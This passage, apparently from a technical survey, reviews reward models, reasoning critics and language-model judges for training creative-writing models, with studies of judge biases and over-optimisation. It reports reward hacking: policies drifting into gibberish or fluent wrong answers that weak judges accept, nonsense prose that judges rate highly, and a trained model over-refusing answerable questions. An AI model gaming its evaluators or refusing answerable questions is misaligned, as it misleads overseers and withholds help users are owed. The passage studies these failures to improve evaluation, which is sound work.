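The policy trained on the scalar model began to produce gibberish early in training, yet it got the highest score on WritingBench, which uses a language model as its judge. Jia and colleagues conclude that the critic resists reward hacking better than the scalar model and that WritingBench itself is vulnerable to it.

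However, the in-house test is not independent of their methods, because another scalar reward model scores it. They trained that model on human preferences between responses to the same 211 test requests, and report that it agrees closely with human judgments but give no figure. They also changed the reward and the training algorithm together, so the improvement could come from BRPO, the critic, or both.

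People judged only a second pair of systems, both trained from a model that already wrote well. On 166 requests, they preferred the critic-trained version to the starting model 47 times, preferred the starting model 13 times and rated the rest equal. Against the version trained with the scalar model, the critic-trained version won 28 times, lost 18 and tied 120. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. These judgments show that training with the critic helped, but they don't clearly show that it helped more than training with the scalar model.

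### Screenwriters as the source of labels

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used preferences from professional screenwriters instead of forum users. The screenwriters chose the better story continuation in more than 4,000 pairs. Each continuation was based on character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reasoning, and the team kept about 1,400 examples in which its verdict matched the screenwriter's whichever continuation came first.

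The critic then underwent reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on further pairs on which several strong language models agreed. The reward for a confident mistake or a hesitant correct verdict was multiplied by 1.5, and the reward for a confident correct verdict was halved, so that training concentrated on what the critic had not yet mastered.

Screenwriters also labelled the 500 test pairs. The largest critic matched their labels on 68.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 62.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which had special training. A Bradley-Terry model built on the same base model as the critic matched 54.1 per cent. This is the opposite of the LitBench result, where reasoning made a trained model worse.

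| Study | Scalar model | Critic that reasons | Pairs used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | 78% | 72% | 43,827 for both |
| Jia and colleagues | 64.7% | 57.5% | 200,000 for the scalar model, about 10,000 for the critic |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | 54.1% | 68.3% | Over 4,000 from screenwriters, plus machine-labelled pairs |

The amount of data probably explains part of the difference. A Bradley-Terry model must learn readers' taste from the labels, while a critic can also use what the language model has already learned about stories, which matters most when labels are scarce. The training method may also contribute. The LitBench critic only imitated written explanations, whereas reinforcement learning raised the screenwriting critic from 63.1 to 68.3 per cent. The two sets of labels also reflect different tastes, so neither study shows which design is better in general.

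The weak scalar model also deserves some suspicion. According to an appendix to *Rewarding Creativity*, both models were trained on preferences that combined machine annotations with human judgments, so it is unclear how much the scalar model learned from screenwriters. The test pairs were also built to differ in qualities such as dialogue and pacing, so they are probably easier to tell apart than several attempts by one policy.

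The team then used the critic to train a 72-billion-parameter story model, turning comparisons into rewards with a random reference as in BRPO. Human annotators compared its stories with those of three rivals on 300 new prompts:

| Rival | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Same model trained with the scalar reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
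| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

This is stronger evidence than the human comparison for Writing-Zero, because it used more prompts and had far fewer ties. Li and colleagues do not say whether the annotators were screenwriters. The comparison in the second row was also easier to win, since the scalar reward had been only slightly better than guessing. Part of that margin came from the unequal weights. When the rival also had them, annotators preferred the critic-trained model 62.7 per cent of the time.

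### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Training a critic on verdicts alone rewards bad reasoning more often than training on mathematics does. A policy that reasons badly about the fraction problem is unlikely to reach 14 by accident, but a critic has only two possible answers, so bad reasoning reaches the right one half the time. If a critic finds the real difference between two stories in half of all pairs and guesses in the rest, it will be right 75 per cent of the time. A third of its correct verdicts will be guesses, and these will earn the same reward as the others.

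Wang and colleagues measured how often critics reach the correct verdict through flawed reasoning on HelpSteer3, a collection of general requests with paired answers, human preferences and human critiques. They counted a critic's reasoning as sound if it resembled the human critique. Among correct verdicts, the reasoning was flawed in 26 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter critic trained on verdicts. In one example, a critic calls two answers about the French Revolution factually correct and picks the better organised one. The human critic picked the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

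The critic's reasoning matters even though the policy receives only the verdict, because the update that rewards a verdict that is correct by luck also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. A critic that learns to praise organisation will be wrong when the well-organised answer is the false one. For the garage story, a critic might correctly choose the quiet version because of its long sentences, and then reward every later story with long sentences.

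The remedy is to reward the reasons as well. Wang and colleagues had a language model extract the main points from the human critique and from the critic's, and measure how far they overlap. The critic's reward is then

- −1 if its output has the wrong format;
- 0 if the verdict is wrong;
- 1 if the verdict is right but the reasons are not;
- 1 + λ if both are right, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

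Asking a model to compare a critique with a human one was much more reliable than asking it whether the reasoning was sound. In a small test on 49 examples, GPT-5-mini was right 86 per cent of the time when it compared the critiques' main points and 49 per cent when it judged the critique directly.

Most preference data have no human critiques, so the team used the examples that do to train a second model to predict this reward. They kept updating it during training because its predictions grew less accurate as the critic's style changed.

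Rewarding the critic's reasons had a small effect on its verdicts. Wang and colleagues report an overall score of 64.8 per cent for their 7-billion-parameter critic, compared with 61.6 per cent for the same critic trained without those rewards. But the seven benchmark scores behind the 64.8 figure average 63.4, so the actual gain is about 1.9 points. On LitBench, the score rose by 0.4 points, from 65.4 to 65.8 per cent.

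The gain was larger when they used the critics to train a policy on general requests. The policy trained with the improved critic won 52 per cent of comparisons and lost 39 per cent, averaged over four language-model judges. It also wrote shorter responses, so length doesn't explain the advantage. No people judged these outputs, and the requests were not specifically creative.

A later method keeps more of the detail in human critiques. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train a helper model to list the points that a good critique of a particular pair should make, and then to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect. The score for the reasons is

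2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. Suppose that a good critique of two garage stories should make five points, and that the critic gets three right, omits one and misstates one. It scores 6/9, or 0.67, and this is added, with a weight, to the reward for a correct verdict. When every verdict in a group is wrong, the critic revises one critique with the marked list in view but without seeing the label. A revision that reaches the right verdict gives the group a usable signal again. Li and colleagues report better verdicts than earlier methods on seven benchmarks, including LitBench.

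Both methods learned what good reasons look like from HelpSteer3, where an answer often loses because of a factual error or a missed instruction. Reasons are harder to judge in fiction, because two experts may prefer the same story for different but equally good reasons, and a measure of overlap would give one of them a lower score. The screenwriters who labelled the test pairs for *Rewarding Creativity* explained their choices in detail. Those explanations could have been used to check the critic's reasoning about fiction, but the published evaluation compares only the verdicts.

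## Language models as judges: how they score, what they cost and where they are biased

A developer without thousands of labelled pairs can prompt an existing language model to do the scoring, as Fein and colleagues did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on LitBench. A prompted judge needs no training run, and the developer can change its standard by rewriting a paragraph of instructions, though it is just as easy to change it by accident.

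### What goes into a judge and what comes out

The judge's prompt contains the instructions, the request and the texts to be judged, and some developers add a reference text or a few examples of good work.

The set-up around a judge can greatly change its verdicts. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge of Chinese greetings built from several prompted models. One model argued for the greeting and another argued against it. A judge then weighed the arguments, and a reviewer checked the decision. The test set had 1,000 greetings that users had often clicked on and copied, and 1,000 with less engagement. The full system classified 87.6 per cent of them correctly. It accepted only 7.4 per cent of the popular greetings when the model arguing in favour was removed, and almost every greeting when the model arguing against was removed.

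The simplest output is a score for one text, but scores tend to bunch together, and identical scores would give GRPO no signal. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), GPT-4o scored 16 language models on a traditional kind of creativity test, with tasks such as listing uses for a bicycle inner tube. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average scores for the number of ideas and for their range were both about 5, with almost no variation.

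The expected score is a way to get finer distinctions from the same judge. Before the judge prints a mark, it assigns a probability to each mark it could print. The program reads these probabilities and computes

expected score = Σ k × p(k)

where p(k) is the probability of mark k. Suppose the judge is deciding between 6, 7 and 8 for two versions of the garage story:

| Story | p(6) | p(7) | p(8) | Most likely mark | Expected score |
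|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The farce | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 7 | 7.00 |
| The quiet story | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 7 | 7.35 |

The expected scores differ even though the most likely marks are equal. Computing expected scores requires access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. It also works less well when the judge writes out its reasons first, because the reasons usually settle the mark, leaving nearly all the probability on one number. Breaking ties is also risky, because GRPO gives chance differences of a few hundredths as much weight as real ones.

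The third kind of output is a choice between two texts. The judge doesn't have to apply a numerical scale consistently, but the program has to convert its choices into a number for each rollout.

### The win-rate reward

One conversion is the win rate, the share of the other rollouts in its group that a rollout beats. For a group of G rollouts,

win rate of rollout i = (wins + ½ × ties) / (G − 1)

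Four versions of the garage story make six pairs. Suppose D beats the other three, B and C both beat A, and the judge rates B and C equal. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rates are 0 for A, 0.5 for B and C, and 1 for D. GRPO turns these into advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, the same as it gave for marks of 2, 4, 4 and 6.

The average win rate in a group is always 0.5, because every win for one rollout is a loss for another. A developer therefore can't tell from the rewards whether the policy is improving. The win rate also doesn't record how much better the winner was. If the judge ranks eight stories without ties or contradictions, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of one-seventh, and their advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22, whether the stories are nearly identical or range from dreadful to excellent.

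If the judge's preferences form a cycle, as the readers' majorities did for the farce, the quiet story and the ghost story, each story has a win rate of 0.5, so the group gives no signal.

### Counting the calls

In a training step with 128 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt, scoring each rollout once takes 128 × 8 = 1,024 calls to the judge. Eight rollouts form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, so comparing every pair takes 128 × 28 = 3,584 calls, or 7,168 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Each comparison prompt also contains two stories instead of one. The last column of the table assumes 800 tokens per story and excludes the instructions.

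| Method | Calls per prompt | Calls per training step | Story tokens the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 8 | 1,024 | 0.8 million |
| Comparison with one random rollout, as in Writing-Zero | 7 | 896 | 1.4 million |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 3,584 | 5.7 million |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 7,168 | 11.5 million |

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. For 128 prompts with 16 rollouts each, scoring every rollout individually would take 2,048 calls, and comparing every pair in one order would take 15,360. A run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, which also used groups of 16, would need about 80 million calls to compare every pair in both orders.

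Having the judge write out its reasons takes more compute. If it wrote 200 tokens before each verdict, comparing all pairs in both orders would require it to generate about 1.4 million tokens per step, compared with 0.8 million for the policy's stories.

The judge is also a second model to run. If it shares hardware with the policy, it takes up memory that training could use, and if it belongs to another company, the developer pays for every call. That company may also update or withdraw the model mid-project, and the same story may then get a different mark. Even with a fixed model, the developer has to record which version of the prompt produced which rewards, because editing the prompt in effect changes the reward.

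Someone also has to check the judge's preferences against those of human readers. If they agree on about 70 per cent of pairs, measuring that rate to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 320 human-labelled pairs. The result can become outdated as training changes the policy's style.

The developer needs a different judge to evaluate the trained policy, because training aims to raise the scores from the judge that supplied the rewards. The second judge is useful only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first.

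### A judge and a reward model for Chinese greetings

Wei and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to write greetings for occasions such as Chinese New Year or the purchase of a car.

The multi-model system described above produced 7,896 pairs of greetings, each with one marked as preferred, and Wei and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on such pairs. The competing reward came from a single prompted judge that scored good greetings 1 and bad ones 0. To improve the judge's prompt, one model wrote bad greetings that were hard to tell from good ones, and when the judge misclassified a greeting, another model diagnosed the mistake and suggested a change to the prompt. Both rewards therefore drew on language models' judgments, so the experiment does not compare a judge with a reward model trained on readers' choices.

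The judge was lenient. It accepted 97.7 per cent of the popular greetings in the 2,000-greeting test set, and its precision of 78.5 per cent implies that it also accepted about 27 per cent of the others.

Trained evaluators scored the trained policies' greetings on language, creativity, emotional effect, cultural fit and content. The evaluators were graduate-educated interns and full-time employees living in China. The table shows the share of greetings with an acceptable weighted average score.

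| Training | Common occasions | Less common occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Judge's reward | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then the reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then the judge's reward | 93.0% | 90.2% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge gives better results than the reward model, but its lead over the best reward-model version is 0.4 points on common occasions and 1.2 points on less common ones. The published rates are all multiples of 0.2 per cent, which would fit 500 greetings per model. If so, the 0.4-point lead is two greetings, and chance could easily produce either lead. When both versions began with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers before any reinforcement learning), the reward model was slightly ahead. Without fine-tuning, training with the reward model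 did not converge.

The judge's clearer advantage is that it worked without the fine-tuning stage or a set of preference pairs. On its own, it raised the share of acceptable greetings for common occasions from 57.6 to 95.0 per cent. However, the judge passed 96.6 per cent of the trained policy's greetings for these occasions. If each greeting passes independently at that rate, all eight greetings pass in about three-quarters of groups of eight, and those groups give no training signal.

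Greetings are also much easier to judge than stories, because they are short and conventional, and none of the marks depended on whether the ending resolved an earlier clue. Wei and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for long stories, poetry or scripts.

### Order effects

A judge that compares two texts may favour the first or the second because of its position. When Jia and colleagues prepared the critic for Writing-Zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human label in both orders on only half of the pairs. The order changed its verdict on at most the other half, because it must have disagreed with the label in both orders on some of those pairs.

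Averaging a judge's choices over both orders can cancel most of its bias towards the story that comes first. Suppose the quiet story is better than the farce by 0.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so an unbiased judge would choose it 60 per cent of the time. A judge that adds 0.8 to the score of whichever story comes first would choose the quiet story 77 per cent of the time when it comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second. The average over the two orders is 58.5 per cent.

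Many developers use a stricter rule. A story wins only if the judge chooses it in both orders, and otherwise the pair counts as a tie. If the two verdicts are independent, the quiet story wins 31 per cent of the time, the farce wins 14 per cent, and 55 per cent of pairs are ties. Neither story gains from its position, but the developer pays for two calls per pair and gets no preference from more than half of them.

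If a judge sees each pair only once in training, putting the pair in random order reduces the harm from its preference for the first position. The preference then adds noise to the rewards without favouring any kind of story. A fixed order would favour the same rollouts in every comparison. If eight equally good stories always appeared in the order the policy wrote them, the judge in the example would give the first an average win rate of 0.69 and the last 0.31.

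### Length and vocabulary

Swapping the order does not correct a judge's preference for features of the text itself. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of up to five sentences, each based on a set of three words such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Removing people who had not followed the instructions and stories that were much too short or too long left 431 stories.

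Two psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing acted as expert raters. A separate group of 96 lay readers rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings for each. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 served as judges and rated all 431. These were the average marks for creativity, out of 5:

| Raters | Stories by people | Stories by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
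| Model judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The model judges rated machine-written stories about 1.85 points higher, or roughly 2.8 standard deviations. Lay readers also rated them higher, but by a smaller margin, while experts rated them lower.

Ismayilzada and colleagues then looked for measurable features that predicted the ratings. These are the regression coefficients for the most informative ones:

| Feature of the story | Experts | Lay readers | Model judges |
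|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different words | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Difference in meaning from other stories on the same three words | 0.56 | −0.32 | −0.58 |
| Surprise from one sentence to the next | 0.09 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The model judges gave higher scores to stories with more distinct words, which are usually longer. They gave lower scores to stories that were unlike the rest, while the experts gave those stories higher scores. Such a judge would favour a long, typical garage story over a short, unusual one.

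The coefficients should be interpreted with some caution because the regression pooled human and model stories. The models' stories used more distinct words and were more alike, so a judge that scored them higher for any other reason would produce a similar pattern. The regression also doesn't show how a judge would rank eight stories from the same policy, which would differ less in length and vocabulary.

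The lay readers' explanations also give some reason to doubt that they simply enjoyed rich prose. When asked how they recognised machine-written stories, they mentioned wordiness, repeated phrases and "lots of pointless adjectives". They guessed the author correctly 81 per cent of the time, yet rated the machine's stories more creative.

### Heilig's nonsense sentences

*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star from March 2026, describes a test of ornate wording by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig began with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched variations on roughly the same subject, adding words from categories such as parts of the body, film noir and technical jargon. He asked OpenAI's models to rate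 the literary quality of each out of 10.

The most extreme versions barely meant anything. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". The models consistently rated such nonsense above the plain text, even with reasoning mode on. Heilig tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, so newer models than the judges in the short-story study also have this weakness.

The research had not been peer reviewed when AFP reported it, and the report gives no average scores, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The plain sentences are also easy to outscore, since a reader might reasonably give them 3 out of 10. A judge that gave the nonsense 5 would be making a smaller mistake than one that gave it 9.

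Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who took no part in the research, told AFP that the effect leaves processes with little human oversight open to exploitation. But he doubted that people are very different in this respect. The short-story study gives his view some support, since lay readers' ratings also rose with the number of different words, although the two expert raters' marks did not.

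Heilig also reported that a GPT model began to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment" after he published a similar experiment in August 2025. He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. A judge that passes a published test may therefore have learned the test sentences and still be biased.

*What is Good?* (2026) weakened literary passages one feature at a time, such as vocabulary, rhythm, voice or sentence structure, and found that the ratings of two reasoning models were much more sensitive to structure and voice than to vocabulary alone. This doesn't necessarily contradict Heilig, because removing good words is different from adding showy ones. A judge might barely lower its score when a fine passage loses its best adjectives, yet still give extra marks to a weak passage stuffed with jargon. Heilig's variations also changed more than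 vocabulary, since the most extreme ones broke ordinary sentence structure.

The same study found that the models' explanations did not always match what affected their scores. A judge may therefore favor ornate prose even if its explanations never mention it. A developer can test for this bias more directly by comparing the judge's scores for plain and ornate versions of the same scene.

### Machine style and the name of the author

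The preference for machine-written stories could come from a judge recognising its own style, or from a taste that many language models share. Ismayilzada and colleagues' design can't distinguish these explanations, because the three judges rated stories by 60 models together. The models' stories did share a style. For example, "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in them, while the most frequent five-word phrases in the human stories occurred twice.

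The bias reverses when a judge is told who wrote a text, and the judge then favors the version labeled as human. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), researchers used passages modeled on Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one small incident in many styles. They asked 556 people and a panel of language models which of two versions better captured a given style, and sometimes swapped the labels that identified the human version. The same passage was chosen more often when it was labeled as human-written. According to *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025), a notice from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, the bias was 2.5 times as strong in the models as in people.

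So a model can favour machine prose when the prompt doesn't identify the author and mark it down when the prompt says a machine wrote it. A developer can remove the label's effect by leaving the label out. If a reward compares the policy's story with a reference text, a prompt that says a human wrote the reference puts the policy's story at a disadvantage regardless of its quality.

In the short-story study, the experts' preference for human stories is not a pure measure of quality either. The stories were unlabelled, but the two experts identified the author correctly 94 per cent of the time, and they may have marked some stories down because they sounded machine-written.

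Lay readers' preference for machine stories extends beyond five-sentence exercises. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Menschen mögen KI-Geschichten lieber* ("People prefer AI stories") describes experiments in which about 2,500 adults rated short stories by published authors or by ChatGPT in the same style. Nearly all groups rated ChatGPT's stories higher. The researchers suggest that machine stories are clearer and less complex. Ismayilzada and colleagues found the machine's sentences more complex, which conflicts with this explanation unless readers were responding to simple plots told in elaborate language.

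### Agreement with professionals on ideas

Bhat and colleagues compared language-model judges with 678 professionals in advertising, marketing and strategy, who chose between pairs of suggestions for 100 brands. Sixteen language models wrote the suggestions, which were campaign ideas, deliberately unconventional ideas or short insights about customers. The study covered 11,012 pairs. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the same pairs in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts differed.

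The researchers ranked the 16 models by the professionals' choices and by each judge's choices, then measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They tried three prompts. In one they asked for the view of a creative strategist, in another they stressed surprise, and in the third they balanced creativity with craft and discouraged verbosity, needless metaphor and showy vocabulary. The table shows their published correlations, averaged over the three kinds of suggestion.

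| Judge | Strategist prompt | Surprise prompt | Creativity-and-craft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The individual correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.63. The prompt that warned against showy writing gave GPT-4o its best match with the professionals and Claude its worst, so an instruction that corrects one judge may not help another. Some correlations varied widely with the prompt. For customer insights, GPT-4o's correlation with the professionals was 0.17 under the strategist prompt and 0.52 under the creativity-and-craft prompt.

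Bhat and colleagues, who work for Springboards.ai, a company with a commercial interest in creative work with language models, conclude that judges must not replace expert review. Their data are more favourable to the judges than that conclusion suggests. The professionals themselves hardly distinguished the 16 models, and the best model would beat the worst only about 61 per cent of the time. With models that close, even a second panel of professionals might rank them rather differently. However, with only 16 models, a correlation needs to be about 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only 5 of the 27 correlations reach that level.

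Ranking models also tests a different ability from the one training requires, which is comparing individual outputs. A judge could rank 16 models badly because they are nearly equal, and still identify the better of two suggestions fairly often. It could also rank them well by recognising each model's typical style, and still be useless for choosing between eight attempts by one policy.

Judges may do better on qualities with a clear definition. *CLIN* (2026) tested seven judges against human ratings of short Persian literary texts on six dimensions. Whether a person or a model had written the text made little difference to the judges' agreement with people on the more structured dimensions, which came from a standard psychological test of creativity, but it mattered more for overall creativity and emotion. The judge closest to people also varied by dimension. It was DeepSeek-V3 for originality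 in the human-written texts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for fluency and elaboration.

Wang and Zhou (2026) report a more optimistic result in *SAGE*. They had a language model assess the cultural, psychological and philosophical qualities of 50 canonical stories, 30 pulp stories and 20 machine-written ones, taking each quality separately over several rounds of reflection. They conclude that such evaluation can reach "measurement-grade reliability". Reliability here means consistency, and consistent judgements can still be wrong. The canonical stories may also have been easy for the model to recognise, since training data contains a great deal of writing about them.

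Separating the qualities seems to have helped a little. Wang and Zhou's three kinds of score correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.68. In the short-story study, the model judges' marks for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness correlated at 0.92 to 0.99, so the four marks contained barely more information than one.

### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging repeated scores reduces random variation but not systematic bias, so the judge favours the same irrelevant feature more consistently. Suppose two garage stories are equally good, but the judge scores the more ornate one half a point higher on average, and each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The ornate story comes out ahead 64 per cent of the time with one score per story and 92 per cent of the time with the average of 16, which costs the developer 16 times as much.

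Adding judges helps if their biases differ. In a panel of three, one judge's preference for its own style affects only a third of the average. But the three judges in the short-story study agreed closely. Their intraclass correlation, which measures how far raters give the same marks to the same items, was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the four qualities. Averaging their scores left the 1.85-point preference for machine stories in place. In the marketing study, the three judges often put OpenAI's o3 near the top under the strategist prompt, while the professionals placed it near the middle, so a majority vote would have kept that mistake.

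| Source of error | More marks from the same judge | Both orders | Judges from several developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Reduced | Reduced slightly | Reduced |
| Preference for a position | Remains | Largely cancels | Reduced if the judges lean different ways |
| Preference for its own style | Remains | Remains | Diluted |
| Preference for length or ornate wording | Remains | Remains | Remains if the judges share it |

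Close agreement within a panel can therefore mean that the judges are accurate or that they share a bias, and developers need human ratings to determine which. The result also depends on whom they ask. In the short-story study, lay readers shared the judges' preference for machine-written stories, but the experts did not.

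## What a model learns when it is trained against a judge

The tests of judges so far used fixed sets of texts, but in training, the texts change in response to the judge. Each update makes high-scoring texts more common, whether they scored high because they were good or because the judge was wrong.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge ranks garage stories correctly, except that it gives full marks to any story whose last paragraph explains how moving the story was. The policy initially writes such an ending once in 1,000 attempts, so a developer who checks the judge on 500 stories has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no such ending. Training samples far more stories than that. If every update doubles the odds of such an ending, about half of all stories will have one after ten updates. The judge will then score about half of the stories wrongly, even though it has not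 changed.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's benchmark accuracy may be misleading if the texts the current policy produces differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

### The measured reward rises while the true one falls

Over-optimisation means raising the measured reward so far that the true reward drops. Studying it with human readers is laborious because they must score a great many texts at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy models on its preference labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

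They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. For best-of-N selection it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection;
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects the early gain and β the later damage, and both depend on the proxy. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score would be 0.90 for the best of 16 attempts, peak at 1.00 for the best of about 150, and drop to 0.75 for the best of about 22,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell.

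Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to texts unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns that longer is always better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy's score would be real, so the true score would keep rising.

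A penalty for drifting away from the starting policy had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. More preference data did help. In a larger version of the experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the attainable gain grows roughly as

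√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation has nothing left to gain. The logarithm makes data an expensive remedy, since going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would raise the limit by only 41 per cent. Developers can also retrain the reward model on the policy's new outputs. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), this reduces over-optimisation, but the improvement levels off after about three rounds.

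### The same pattern with known answers

The gold score in these experiments is another model's opinion. Mathematics offers a firmer standard, because a researcher can train a policy on a judge's verdicts and then check its answers against the key. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, did this with small models and grade-school problems. The judges saw each problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for a policy with half a billion parameters, on problems kept out of training:

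| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after 150 updates | Answers that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The wrong answers that the judges accepted were usually fluent. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Judges that were initially better at telling right solutions from wrong ones were harder to fool, but even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training.

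Wang also trained the policies on the true answers. The half-billion model had no detectable gain from these either, so the best judge may not be the reason its accuracy stayed flat under that judge. The collapse under the weakest judge does point to the judge, because accuracy barely moved when the model was trained on true answers. A policy three times as large gained about five percentage points from the true answers but had no detectable gain from any judge.

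A Google DeepMind team found a similar pattern with much stronger models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The reward kept rising after accuracy peaked and began to fall. When the policy also played a critic that argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 and then held up. Training on known answers reached 77.3 per cent. The critic needed a word limit because without one it won almost every argument by writing at length.

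Kenton and colleagues could see the peak only because they had the answers. A developer who trains a policy on garage stories has no such curve, so can't tell from the rewards when to stop.

### Mild doubts that become rules

A policy can also learn something from a judge more strongly than the judge's own confidence supports. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". To discourage guessing, they had the judge accept only answers it rated more than 98 per cent likely to be right. The judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer only 96 per cent likely to be right.

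The judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of states that no longer exist. After training, Llama 3.1 refused 98 per cent of the questions about such capitals that it had answered correctly before, none of which were in the training data. Most of the knowledge remained, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94 per cent of the questions it had refused. In a separate test with a less strict grader, changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers raised the refusal rate from 5 to 90 per cent.

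Single verdicts had much less influence. When the judge rewarded a wrong answer, the effect was mostly limited to that question, and giving a grader the right answers corrected only about one new answer in a hundred. The policy had generalised from features it could recognise without the judge, such as the kind of question or the length of the answer.

Overall accuracy and refusal rate did not show the loss. The experiment concerns short factual answers, but fiction also has recognisable kinds, such as first-person stories. A judge that scores these slightly lower than other stories might produce a policy that never writes in the first person, and the average reward would not show it.

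### Training smaller judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapted Gao and colleagues' design to judges that reason before scoring. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses to a broad mix of requests on a scale of 0 to 9. Liu, Yu and colleagues used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges.

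Some of these judges returned a score directly. The others reasoned first. They learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then underwent GRPO training with the reward

1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

A judge that gives a score of 5 when the gold-standard score is 7 receives a reward of 0.95. This second stage mainly taught the judges to stop producing malformed output.

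The researchers then used each judge to train three policies with GRPO: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They sampled eight rollouts per request, used the judge's expected score as the reward, and trained for up to 1,200 updates. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

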